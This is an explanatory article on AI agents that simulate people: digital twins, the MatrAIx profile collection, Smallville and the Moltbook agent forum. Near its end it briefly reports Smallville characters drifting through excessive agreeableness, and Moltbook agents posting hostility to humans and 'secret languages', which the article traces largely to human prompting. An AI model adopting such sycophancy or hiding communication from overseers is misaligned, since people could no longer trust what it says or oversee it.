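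Michael Bernstein, Park's co-author and co-founder, said in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person but seems to be enough to get a sense of their attitudes.

### Personality scores and games for money

The personality questionnaire has 44 statements, and the researchers average a person's ratings into five scores between 1 and 5, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Counting exact matches makes little sense for these scores, because a prediction of 3.4 for someone who scored 3.5 is very good but would count as a miss. The paper therefore uses the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and real scores, and the correlation, which measures whether high predictions go with high scores.

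Predicting the average score for everyone produces an error of 0.65 points, the same as the demographic twins. The error falls to 0.57 for the interview twins, 0.49 for the questionnaire twins and 0.47 for the combined twins. The participants' own scores changed by 0.30 points in two weeks, so the combined twins' error is about halfway between 0.65 and that figure.

The correlations look better, though the choice of correlation matters. The paper's main figure compares each person's five scores with their twin's, to test whether the twin gets the shape of the profile right. The combined twins reach 0.86, against 0.95 for the retest. But even the demographic twins reach 0.73, although their errors are no smaller than if everyone had been given the average scores. This is presumably because most people's profiles have a similar shape, as people tend to rate themselves as more agreeable than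 neurotic.

A harder test is whether the twins of extraverts score as more extraverted than the twins of introverts. On this test, the interview twins' correlation drops from 0.83 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 when participants were retested. Normalising can make the twins look more accurate than they are. The combined twins' normalised correlation on personality is 1.00, which looks perfect, but their errors are more than 50% larger than the participants' own. The errors can't be normalised, because some people gave identical answers both times, which would mean dividing by zero.

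The economic games are the only part of the study in which participants' choices could earn them money. In one, a player divides $5 with another participant who has no say. In another, a player decides how much of $3 to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. The remaining games test whether people contribute to a common pot and whether they cooperate when betrayal would pay more. Because the games use different ranges, the researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the error.

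The twins failed this test. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. The demographic twins scored 0.27, the interview twins 0.28 and the combined twins 0.29, so adding two hours of life history did not reduce the error. The researchers had predicted in a plan filed in advance that interview twins would beat demographic ones, which held for the GSS and for personality but not here. Within each game, the correlation between what people did and what their interview twins did averaged 0.11. People were far from consistent themselves, with a retest correlation of 0.44, but their own earlier choices still predicted their behaviour much better than their twins did.

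This is probably because people don't talk about such choices. No transcript stated how a participant would play, and the language model found some basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases. Without evidence, the twins defaulted to the model's usual choices. Given no information about a person, Opus 5.5 sends half its money in the trust game and puts half into the common pot. The combined twins sent 52% and contributed 56%, while real participants sent 68% and contributed 74%. A simulated bank run would consist of similar decisions about money and how far to trust strangers.

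### Five experiments with the effects too large

The five experiments came from a large project to replicate published research. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medicines either on purpose or by accident, and then chose whether to spend their time on tasks such as assigning blame. In another, they recalled either stepping into a quarrel between friends or staying out of it, and rated how much good stepping in had done or would have done. Each twin went into the same condition as its participant.

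The researchers measured each effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Four of the five experiments produced a clear effect in people, and the combined twins showed an effect in the same direction in all four. The fifth produced no clear effect in either people or twins. Across the five, the size of the twins' effects correlated at 0.92 with the size of people's, though with so few experiments the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.99.

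The effect sizes were far off. For the quarrel, *d* was 0.90 in people and 5.18 in the combined twins, and across the studies the twins exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. This was partly because twins within a group answered too much alike, which shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator of *d*. A researcher who relied on the twins to plan the medicine experiment would recruit 25 people per group, but the real effect calls for 94.

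Park and colleagues compared the effects between groups, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives, in 30 combinations of experiment and grouping. The human participants showed a reliable difference in two, about as many as chance would produce. The combined twins showed 12, and 11 of those did not appear in the participants. Some of the 11 might appear in a larger human sample, but for now a campaign that used the twins to target its messages would mostly be tailoring them to differences that nobody has observed in people.

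### Columbia's twins meet new questions

At Columbia University, the marketing scholar Olivier Toubia and his colleagues built their twins from questionnaires alone. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025), they asked over 2,000 people more than 500 questions in several waves, and repeated earlier tasks in the last wave to measure how consistent people's responses were. They released the data so that others could build and test twins of the same people.

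The early results were as good as Stanford's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the twins got 72% of the held-back answers right, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. It also notes, as a warning sign, that twins had reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, then ran a harder test. They invited the same participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, with materials that neither the people nor their twins had seen before. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. For each outcome, the researchers compared each person's answer with their twin's.

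The correlation between the two averaged about 0.2. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that the twins' answers account for, which is 4%. Another way to read the number is to suppose that someone uses the twins to sort people into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. If the answers follow bell curves, the share of people who land in the correct half is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

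which is 56% for a correlation of 0.2. Tossing a coin would get 50%. A campaign that could test its message on every voter's twin, as the grandest version of Park's plan would allow, would gain very little from twins of this quality.

The paper's title refers to a fairground mirror because the twins distorted people's answers in five ways. Their answers varied less than people's do, because they stayed too close to the answers the language model gives with no information about anyone. They resembled the answers of a twin built from demographics more than those of the actual person. They were too rational and too well informed. They were also biased in certain directions, such as towards a kinder view of people and of technology. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or politics away from the centre. Adding the full set of 500 answers to a person's demographics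 barely helped.

Stanford's twins show a similar pattern for education and income. They were least accurate for participants who had not finished high school and for those with household incomes under $10,000. But those participants also changed their own answers most over the two weeks, so not all of the gap comes from the language model. The two projects' results differ on politics, where the Stanford interview twins were least accurate for moderates. The Stanford study included only about two dozen participants who had not finished high school, so it provides little evidence about the people who would be hardest to reach for a worldwide simulation.

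### Why the headline numbers differ

Columbia's twins had an accuracy of 88% but a correlation of only 0.2, partly because the two metrics measure different things. Normalised accuracy counts every answer that a twin gets right, including those it would get right by treating everyone the same. A correlation across people rises only if the twins capture how people differ from one another. The question about the policeman, with an accuracy of 100% and a correlation of −0.01, is an extreme case.

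But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the combined Stanford twins correlate at 0.64 with the participants. The method used there estimates the opinion behind a coarse set of options and tends to give slightly higher figures than a plain correlation, but 0.64 is still far above 0.2.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. The Stanford twins had to predict opinions about government spending or abortion after reading a person's answers to dozens of related questions, or two hours of conversation that covered their politics. For example, a twin based on a questionnaire might have to predict someone's view of sex before marriage when it already had their view of sex between teenagers. Columbia's new studies tested twins on subjects less like those in their source data. The Stanford study did this only once,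 with the games, and its correlation fell to 0.11, below Columbia's average.

The interviews don't explain the difference either, because at Stanford, twins built from questionnaires predicted the GSS as well as twins built from interviews.

The newest Stanford paper responds to Columbia's work by running the same checks on its own twins. Its demographic twins have the fault that Peng and colleagues described. These twins' answers match those of a model given no information 75% of the time and match the person's only 61% of the time. The combined twins match the model given no information 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. They also match the person slightly more often than they match the demographic stereotype, by 3.6 percentage points. The gap in accuracy between education groups shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.7. Only the excessive rationality in the games is unchanged.

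This is good evidence that Columbia's distortions are not a fixed property of digital twins. But the favorable comparisons all use the GSS, where the Stanford twins perform best, so they don't show how those twins would have done on the 19 new studies that produced Columbia's 0.2. Simile's customers mostly ask about products and messages that don't exist yet, which is closer to Columbia's test than to Stanford's.

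The Stanford team has an interest in the outcome, because it includes Simile's three founding computer scientists and another senior author, Robb Willer, holds equity in the company. The team states that it designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed. The participants consented only to academic use, so Simile can't sell these 1,052 twins, and the company's own agents need separate tests. The team's advice to policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, says that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

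Columbia's researchers are also still working on twins. In August 2026 they introduced a free, non-profit platform where anyone can survey the Twin-2K-500 twins or add twins of other people in a standard format. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Toubia (2026) calls the predictive record so far "mixed" and argues that researchers need cheap and easy ways to run more studies. The group demonstrated the platform by running 19 experiments on the twins.

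### Newer models, and cheaper rivals

If weak language models caused the twins' failures, better models should reduce them. In the 2026 Stanford results, GPT-4o and the newer Opus 5.5 simulated the same people. On the GSS, Opus 5.5 scored about four percentage points higher, whatever information it received. Its personality predictions were also better. Its predictions in the games were not, and its interview twins tracked people's choices there slightly less well than GPT-4o's did.

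In some respects the newer twins are less like a population of people. Among the interview twins, the spread of GSS answers fell from 93% of the participants' spread to 84%, and the median exaggeration of experimental effects rose from a factor of 3.3 to 5.2. Opus 5.5 is also too consistent, repeating 96% of its answers when given the same interview twice, while people repeat about 80%. GPT-4o repeated 79%, and once the researchers correct for this kind of noise, the two models' correlations with people on the GSS are indistinguishable. Much of the newer model's advantage may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than a more accurate representation of the participants.

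The twins' opinions are also too consistent. In the combined twins, correlations between GSS answers are 1.7 times as strong as in real people, and attitudes follow ideology much more closely. A society of such twins would have fewer people with an unexpected mix of views, who are often the people a persuader most wants to find. A simulated debate among the twins would also start out more polarised than the real one.

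*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines a related problem, that a personality questionnaire may not measure the same thing in twins as in people even if a twin's score is right. Researchers check this by testing for metric invariance, which holds if each statement is tied to its trait equally strongly in both groups. The Stanford results give reason to worry that it doesn't hold, because twins built from interviews or questionnaires answer the statements about a trait more uniformly than people do. Their internal consistency is 0.90 to 0.92 on a scale where people score 0.84, which the researchers attribute to the twins' steadier answers.

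Training a model helps more than improving its prompt. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, on some participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on others. It reached 75.2% on the GSS, ahead of Opus 5.5, and the median exaggeration of the experimental effects disappeared. This supports Park's argument that instructions alone can't teach a model how people behave. But the smaller model had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions, and the researchers warn that such training may not carry over to new ones. In the games, it cut the error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Training on demographics alone reached only 62.2% on the GSS, so detailed data about each person was still essential.

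The researchers also trained decision trees, a standard statistical method that involves no language model, on the questionnaires. The trees reached 72.6%, the same as the combined twins. When trained on only 200 people's answers to the target question, they reached 69.8%, the same as the interview twins. Someone who can put a question to 200 members of a panel can therefore predict the other members' answers about as well without interviews.

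The 2022 GSS, which is free to download, matched the group's overall distribution of answers more closely than the combined twins did. The twins' average total variation distance from the participants' answers was 0.106, well below the 0.15 that Park regards as strong evidence for a decision, and the GSS's was 0.071. However, the GSS can't be used to distinguish between participants. Predicting that everyone would give its most common answer was correct for 56% of answers, compared with 72% for the combined twins on the same questions.

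## MatrAIx and its 8.3 billion generated profiles

Generated profiles need no interviews, so researchers can make many more of them than digital twins. In August 2026, Xiaomin Li of Harvard, Yuexing Hao of MIT and a large team of contributors described a collection of 8.3 billion profiles, about one for every person alive. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents the collection as a way to test chatbots, websites and apps on simulated users before real ones see them. In the French press, Imperatrice (2026) put more emphasis on the number, reporting in *Ces chercheurs ont créé 8,3 milliards d’humains virtuels pour tester des produits* that the researchers had created 8.3 billion virtual humans.

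Ton, Ingels and colleagues (2024), in *A global dataset of 7 billion individuals with socio-economic characteristics*, had already generated a synthetic person for everyone alive in 2015 and grouped them into two billion households, for research on topics such as environmental risk and the spread of disease. MatrAIx's profiles are far more detailed, but they are not linked into families. The program generates each one separately, so a profile may list a household of five when the other four members are not in the data.

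The team started with about 10 billion records and removed about 250 million that matched another record on 14 key attributes. It then discarded another 1.35 billion to reach the size it wanted. In the paper's detailed accounts, the final total is closer to 8.4 billion than 8.3 billion.

### How the team makes a profile

A complete profile is a set of answers to 1,290 multiple-choice questions.

| Group | Attributes | Examples |
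|---|---|---|
| Background | 238 | age bracket, region, main language, education |
| Psychology | 210 | personality, religiosity, political leaning, risk tolerance |
| Capability | 331 | subject expertise, skill with Excel, style of commenting code |
| Behaviour | 124 | to-do lists, sleep schedule, use of AI tools |
| Lifestyle | 387 | knitting, hip-hop, Italian food, exercise |

At least 110 of the attributes concern how someone programs or uses programming tools, while seven cover risk and decision-making. That emphasis suits testing software better than simulating humanity, because most people have never written code.

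Nearly all the profiles are synthetic. The program fills in one attribute at a time, starting with basic ones such as age and region, and each later choice depends on some of the earlier ones. It gives every possible answer a weight:

weight = share of the whole population × adjustments for earlier answers × (1 if the combination is possible, 0 if not)

Li and colleagues work through an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that 15% of all people speak English at a native level, as do 60% of those whose main language is English and 35% of those in North America. For a North American whose main language is English, the weight of "native" is

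0.15 × (0.60 ÷ 0.15) × (0.35 ÷ 0.15) = 1.40

The same calculation gives "fluent" a weight of 0.42 and "basic" 0.05, and a rule excludes "none". Dividing each weight by the total gives "native" a 75% chance. The team multiplies the two adjustments because no single source reports all the combinations. This treats language and region as separate evidence, although they overlap heavily, since most North Americans speak English. The team can weaken an adjustment to allow for the overlap.

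The program uses 6,999 direct links between attributes, fewer than 1% of the possible pairs. The team adds a link where a published source breaks one attribute down by another. A language model also suggests pairs, which people accept or reject. If nobody has tabulated how a taste for hip-hop varies with attitudes to risk, the profiles will connect the two only through another attribute, such as age.

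About 2.2 million profiles, or one in 3,800, start from records of real people. When the record is a Wikipedia biography or an Amazon customer's review history, a language model fills in the attributes that the text supports and leaves the rest blank. Six people rated a sample of 100 extracted profiles for quality, giving them an average of 4.1 out of 5. The lowest-scoring criterion, at 3.8, was avoiding claims that the source didn't support.

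### The million that anyone can download

The full collection is private, and MatrAIx offers access on request. The public release is a core set of just under a million profiles.

| Source | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400,000 |
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 |
| Stack Overflow's survey of programmers | 113,120 |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 |
| General Social Survey | 63,532 |
| PRISM, a study of what people want from chatbots | 1,487 |
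| MatrAIx's own volunteers | 355 |

About a third of the profiles in this set therefore describe people in Wikipedia, and a ninth describe people who answered a survey for programmers. The team chose the synthetic profiles to offset such imbalances and bring the whole set close to the world's population in age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. It did not try to match the other 1,286 attributes, or combinations of these four, such as the share of old women living in African villages.

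The team cannot fully meet even its four targets. The United States and Canada have a little under 5% of the world's people, which would be fewer than 50,000 in a set of a million. The General Social Survey alone contributes more than 63,000 Americans, so the set would have too many North Americans even if the team had added no synthetic ones. The survey-based profiles also have little detail, because the team fills them in from only 18 of the survey's variables. Many of the respondents must have answered decades ago, since the survey questions only a few thousand people at a time.

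The volunteers are the only people who answered MatrAIx's own questionnaire, and they come from a much wider range of countries. But they are so few that only about 63 represent sub-Saharan Africa's more than one billion people. The team recruited them through social media and university email lists and did not verify their answers. About 3.4% of those who gave an age said they were 85 or older, a surprisingly high share for people recruited this way.

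Where national statistics exist, they can determine the mix of people in a set of profiles. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* includes separate sets for the United States, Japan, India and Singapore, each based on that country's population figures. Census data can show how many farmers Bihar has, but not what a farmer there would do when an app asks for a password.

### A few thousand profiles in use

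Nobody has run the 8.3 billion profiles as agents. A profile is only a row of data until someone gives it to a language model with a task. Each profile's attributes take up 645 bytes, so those of the entire collection would fit on a single large hard drive.

Li and colleagues report 18,189 trials on eight tasks, using OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six tasks used about 1,000 profiles per model. The two that involved operating an app, which is much more expensive, used 24 and 20. The models mostly shared the same profiles, so the eight tasks drew on perhaps 6,000 or 7,000 in total, fewer than one in a million of the 8.3 billion. The project's library lists 1,010 tasks, but most are variations on a few templates, and a task can be listed without having been run.

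The agents do not interact with each other, either, because each trial runs separately. Li and colleagues call a world of interacting agents "a deliberate non-goal". MatrAIx therefore matches the number in Park's plan but does not attempt to simulate a society.

Polling all 8.3 billion profiles once would be affordable. If a profile and a short survey take 10,000 tokens, the poll would cost about $8 million at ten cents per million tokens. But the pollster would learn almost nothing more than they would from polling a thousand profiles.

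### What the 400 trials tested

The main check on the agents was whether they act out the traits in their profiles. The team picked ten traits that show up quickly in writing: emoji use, humour, politeness, storytelling, jargon, long-windedness, formality and three coding habits. It tested each trait in four settings (a survey, a chatbot, a website and a desktop app), with five profiles at one extreme and five at the other, for a total of 400 trials.

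Claude Opus 4.8 both played the users and judged whether their behavior showed the assigned trait. The judge had to quote evidence from what the agent had done, but no one compared its verdicts with human judgments. It passed 366 of 400 trials (91.5%): 96 out of 100 in surveys, 95 on websites, 92 with chatbots and 83 in apps.

An agent that ignored its profile and always wrote in the same way would pass at one extreme and fail at the other, scoring about 50%. The 91.5% pass rate is therefore good but less impressive than it looks. The agents also consistently failed to express some traits. In the app, none of the five agents with impolite profiles was impolite, presumably because Anthropic trains its models to be courteous. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol played the users, the pass rate fell to 79.2%, and none of the 20 characters who were supposed to be long-winded rambled.

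These tests all measure how well an agent plays its assigned profile. Suppose a profile describes a shopper as careful with money, and the agent refuses to pay $2 more for a six-pack of soda. A judge would pass the agent for following its instructions, but only evidence from real shoppers could show whether careful ones actually refuse. An agent could score 100% by playing a crude stereotype, while one that faithfully imitated a real person who is careful with money except when buying soda would fail.

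Li and colleagues write that a result about their agents is "not a direct claim about how a person would behave", and that they haven't shown that the agents withhold information, push back or give up as people do. Mayank Kejriwal's *Can we simulate the world?* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends the system as a screening step before human studies.

### Three models play the same people

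The eight larger tasks provide more evidence about the agents than the 400 trials do, and that evidence is less favorable. In some, results varied so much between models that a company could launch or cancel a product depending on which model it used. In one task, about 1,000 agents considered a new price for the board game Candy Land. With GPT 5.5, 98.3% hesitated to buy, compared with 83.3% with Haiku and 27.0% with Opus. On a page of subscription plans for the software Notion, the share choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% with Opus to 93.9% with Haiku.

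The profiles often had little influence. In the Candy Land task with Opus, agents with cost-sensitive profiles hesitated less often than those with a taste for premium goods (18.4% against 32.4%), but the differences between spending types were not statistically reliable under any model. When asked for their own age band, agents running on Haiku always gave the one in their profile, while those running on GPT 5.5 and Opus matched it about one time in six, the rate expected from guessing among six bands.

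Li and colleagues also compared the models' answers profile by profile on 88 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each model chooses each answer. The median kappa was approximately zero for every pair of models.

Profiles did matter when a trait bore directly on the question. Agents talked with a chatbot for OpenBB, an investment-research tool, and then decided whether they would keep using it. All three models put the four levels of trust in the same order. The agents' written reasons were more specific than their choices. One agent declined a subscription to Apple News+ because it found too little Portuguese or sub-Saharan news and too few engineering titles. That complaint might give a designer something to look into, though no one knows how many real people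 share it.

### Tencent's billion and Park's reply

In 2024, the Chinese company Tencent published PersonaHub, a collection of a billion characters that was not intended as a model of humanity. *Polypersona* (2025), which uses a small part of the collection, explains that Tencent curated the characters from web data to help language models produce varied training material. A model that writes one mathematics problem as a nurse and the next as a carpenter repeats itself less. Tencent released 200,000 of the characters at first, according to a comparison in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

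A Latent Space host asked Park whether his interviews were any better than generated profiles. The host described Tencent's method as crossing every profession with every background, which sounds more like a crude version of MatrAIx than like characters drawn from web pages. Park admired the scale but objected that using such profiles is "merely retrieving the knowledge that is already embedded in the model".

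That is half right for MatrAIx. The makeup of its population comes largely from sources outside the language model, such as the United Nations and the World Bank. But the simulated people's behavior comes entirely from the model, including what a cost-conscious 40-year-old does when the price of a board game goes up. The Candy Land results support Park on this point, because the three models gave different answers, and they would have given similar ones if they had all been retrieving correct knowledge about shoppers.

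### Why eight billion agents may be worth twenty

Large samples are valuable because guesses that are too high cancel out those that are too low, which brings the average close to the truth. This works only to the extent that the agents' errors are independent, and agents that run on the same model share its biases.

Suppose that each agent's error has spread *s* (its standard deviation) and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of the average contains *N* terms of *s*², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair, all divided by *N*². This simplifies to

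variance of the average error = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *N*]

As *N* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero but the first stays the same. The average of *n* agents with independent errors would have a variance of *s*² ÷ *n*, so an unlimited number of correlated agents is only as accurate as *n* = 1 ÷ *r* independent ones. The table assumes a modest correlation of 0.05 and agents whose estimates of what people would pay for something are typically off by $10.

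| Agents | Worth this many independent agents | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10.00 |
| 20 | 10.3 | $3.12 |
| 100 | 16.8 | $2.44 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | $2.26 |
| 8 billion | 20.0 | $2.24 |

Increasing the number of agents from a thousand to eight billion improves the estimate by two cents. If the agents' errors were fully independent, the estimate from eight billion agents would be off by about a hundredth of a cent.

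MatrAIx's results give a rough estimate of *r*. If the three models are treated as a random sample of the models a company might choose, *r* is approximately the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between models. That share is about 0.02 for choosing a university course, 0.04 for scheduling a medical check-up and 0.55 for Candy Land. An unlimited number of agents would then provide only as much information as about 60, 23 and two independent agents, respectively. Three models are very few for such an estimate, and it measures correlation between answers, not errors. It also leaves out any mistake that all three models share.

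A pollster who doesn't know about the shared error is worse off with more simulated respondents. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question that 40% of real students and 60% of simulated ones answer correctly. With only a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around 60% enough to exclude 40%.

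To fix this, they test the model on similar questions that people have already answered. They find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still cover the human result almost every time, and use no more than that on the new question. For yes-or-no questions, they show that this number can be read as the number of real people the model is worth.

### What better data would change

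Adding more profiles, or more attributes to the existing 1,290, does not reduce the shared error. Data on how people actually behave could reduce it if the data corrects the model's errors about people in general. Lowering *r* from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the typical error in the table from $2.24 to $1, and a very large crowd would be as informative as 100 independent agents instead of 20. But a thousand agents would already be as informative as 91 independent ones, so even much better data would give no reason to run billions.

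Details about individuals don't necessarily help, as the Stanford twins' choices in the economic games showed. Randomised trials are more promising, because training on their results could help a model predict how people in general respond to changes such as a price rise.

A company could also ask a few hundred real people the same question and correct the simulated average by the difference. That works well because the agents share the error, but it requires the human survey that the simulation was supposed to replace. Using several models is cheaper. If their errors were unrelated, three models would be equivalent to three times as many independent agents as one model, but models trained on much the same web text probably share some errors.

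The one real advantage of such a large collection is that a search for almost any kind of person will return a profile. But members of rarer groups have probably written less text that a model could learn from. Park told Latent Space that general models correctly predict about 50 to 60% of behaviour for a general population, but sometimes only 20 to 30% for niche ones. He gave no details of the test, so these figures are weak evidence.

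Symanto's *Can scaling synthetic personas fix AI bias?* describes research by Chulvi, Gonzalez, Fontanella and Rangel, who found that language models systematically distort the worldviews of minorities. The company argues that MatrAIx's scale amplifies this bias, but by the arithmetic above, scale leaves the bias the same size and removes the random variation that might have led someone to notice it. A political campaign that searched the profiles for a small religious community would get thousands of consistent answers, all based on one model's portrayal of that community.

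Only new data from the people concerned would help there. The agent's request for more Portuguese and sub-Saharan news may match what an engineer in Mozambique would miss, or it may have been generated from the labels in the agent's profile. A researcher would have to ask engineers in Mozambique to find out.

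## Smallville, Moltbook and other societies of interacting agents

A simulated world needs agents whose actions change what other agents see, hear and do. MatrAIx's simulated shoppers never meet, and the Stanford twins answered every question alone. Since 2023, researchers have also been building small societies of agents that do interact, and a few very large ones.

### A party in Smallville

Park's first attempt is now mainly of historical interest, though later systems still borrow from its design. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a town that looks like a simple video game, with a café, a bar, a college and some shops. Each of its 25 characters has a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, generated what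 the characters did and said.

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, and GPT-3.5 could read only a limited amount of text at once. The team therefore gave each character a memory outside the model, a dated list in plain sentences of everything the character had done, seen or heard. Whenever a character has to act, the program scores every memory and copies the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

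score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, and rescales each score to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the character last used the memory, so it halves in a little under six days. The language model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking someone on a date got 8. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, so when a student is discussing a chemistry test, memories of the teacher score higher than memories of breakfast.

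Characters that relied on retrieval alone were shallow. When someone asked the student Klaus whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The team added a step it calls reflection. Two or three times a day, the language model processes a character's 100 latest memories, generates three questions about them and adds its conclusions to the character's memories. Klaus's conclusions included his devotion to his research. Maria shared that interest, and he now chose her.

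The last component is planning. Without it, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and one o'clock, because lunch was plausible each time. With it, each character starts the day with a plan of five to eight parts, which the model breaks down into hours and then steps of 5 to 15 minutes. A character can abandon the plan when something happens, such as breakfast catching fire.

To see whether the characters would coordinate, the researchers gave Isabella, who works at the café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Over two days of game time, Isabella invited people and decorated the café, and the news reached 12 other characters. The researchers confirmed this by finding the conversation in which each one heard it. Five of the 12 came, including Maria and Klaus, whom she had asked to go with her. Of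 the seven who didn't come, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never added the party to their plans. The number of pairs of characters who knew of each other rose over the two days from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

In the formal evaluation, a hundred people watched replays of the characters' lives and then ranked five sets of interview answers by believability. One set came from the full system, three from versions without some or all of the memory components, and one from hired workers playing the characters. The full system ranked first and the workers fourth, and removing each component made the answers less believable.

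That is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning make a character more convincing. It doesn't show whether the characters can predict what real people would do, because Smallville isn't modelled on a real town and nobody knows how many of 12 real neighbours would have come to the party. The researchers reported a single two-day run, which cost thousands of dollars, so it's unclear whether a second run would have brought five guests or none. They did not claim to predict real behaviour, and compared their characters to animated figures in a Disney film.

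The researchers also found that the characters were too polite, a fault that matters more in a society than in an interview. Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, though neither suited her. Each reply could have passed for good manners, but together they changed what she was like. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

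### Moltbook, where the agents copy nobody

Later systems were larger. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Project Sid put up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft, where they took up trades such as farming and mining and followed shared tax rules. AgentSociety ran more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city. OASIS can hold a million agents, partly because many are idle at any moment and not every action requires the language model.

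Moltbook, a still larger society that no researcher had designed, appeared in late January 2026. It is an online forum, laid out like Reddit, that officially admits only AI agents. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents, and each has a text file that describes its personality. They are neither digital twins nor generated profiles. The software prompts each agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post.

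Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Screenshots of their posts spread around the world. Andrej Karpathy, one of Simile's investors, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human accounts behind the agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) of Tsinghua University tried to measure how much of the activity people had prompted, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments written by 55,932 agents in the first two weeks.

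The method relies on the waking schedule. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post more irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours give 0.11, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours give 1.39. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as under human influence and the rest fell in between.

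Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after the site shut down for about 44 hours to fix its security. Every agent's owner had to log in again afterwards.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
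| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Stories about "my human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people drove the viral episodes. Four of the six themes look human-led on this evidence, the "my human" theme came from the site's suggestions to agents, and the origin of the secret languages is unclear. No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent.

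The conclusion is probably right, but the timing data support it only weakly. Only 15.3% of the classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so there is a 51% chance that four picked at random would include no autonomous agents. The threshold is also very strict. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half its visits, with no human involved, scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group.

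The shutdown doesn't settle the question either, because Li gives two incompatible accounts of what followed. In one passage, Li says human-led agents returned first, since 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, Li says autonomous agents resumed before the human operators did, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9% over the following days. Stories about "my human" also fell more steeply than talk of consciousness, though Li attributes the stories to the site and the talk of consciousness to people.

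Stronger, more direct evidence shows that people could steer the society and often did. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all of them on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. It is unknown how much of the rest the agents produced by themselves, partly because 82% of them posted too little for Li to classify.

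### A million agents and no leaders

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes an agent, as living among people changes a person. Their data run to 8 February and include about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments. To measure how much an agent's subjects and views changed over time, they converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

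The first test was whether approval influenced what agents posted next. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. They were not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

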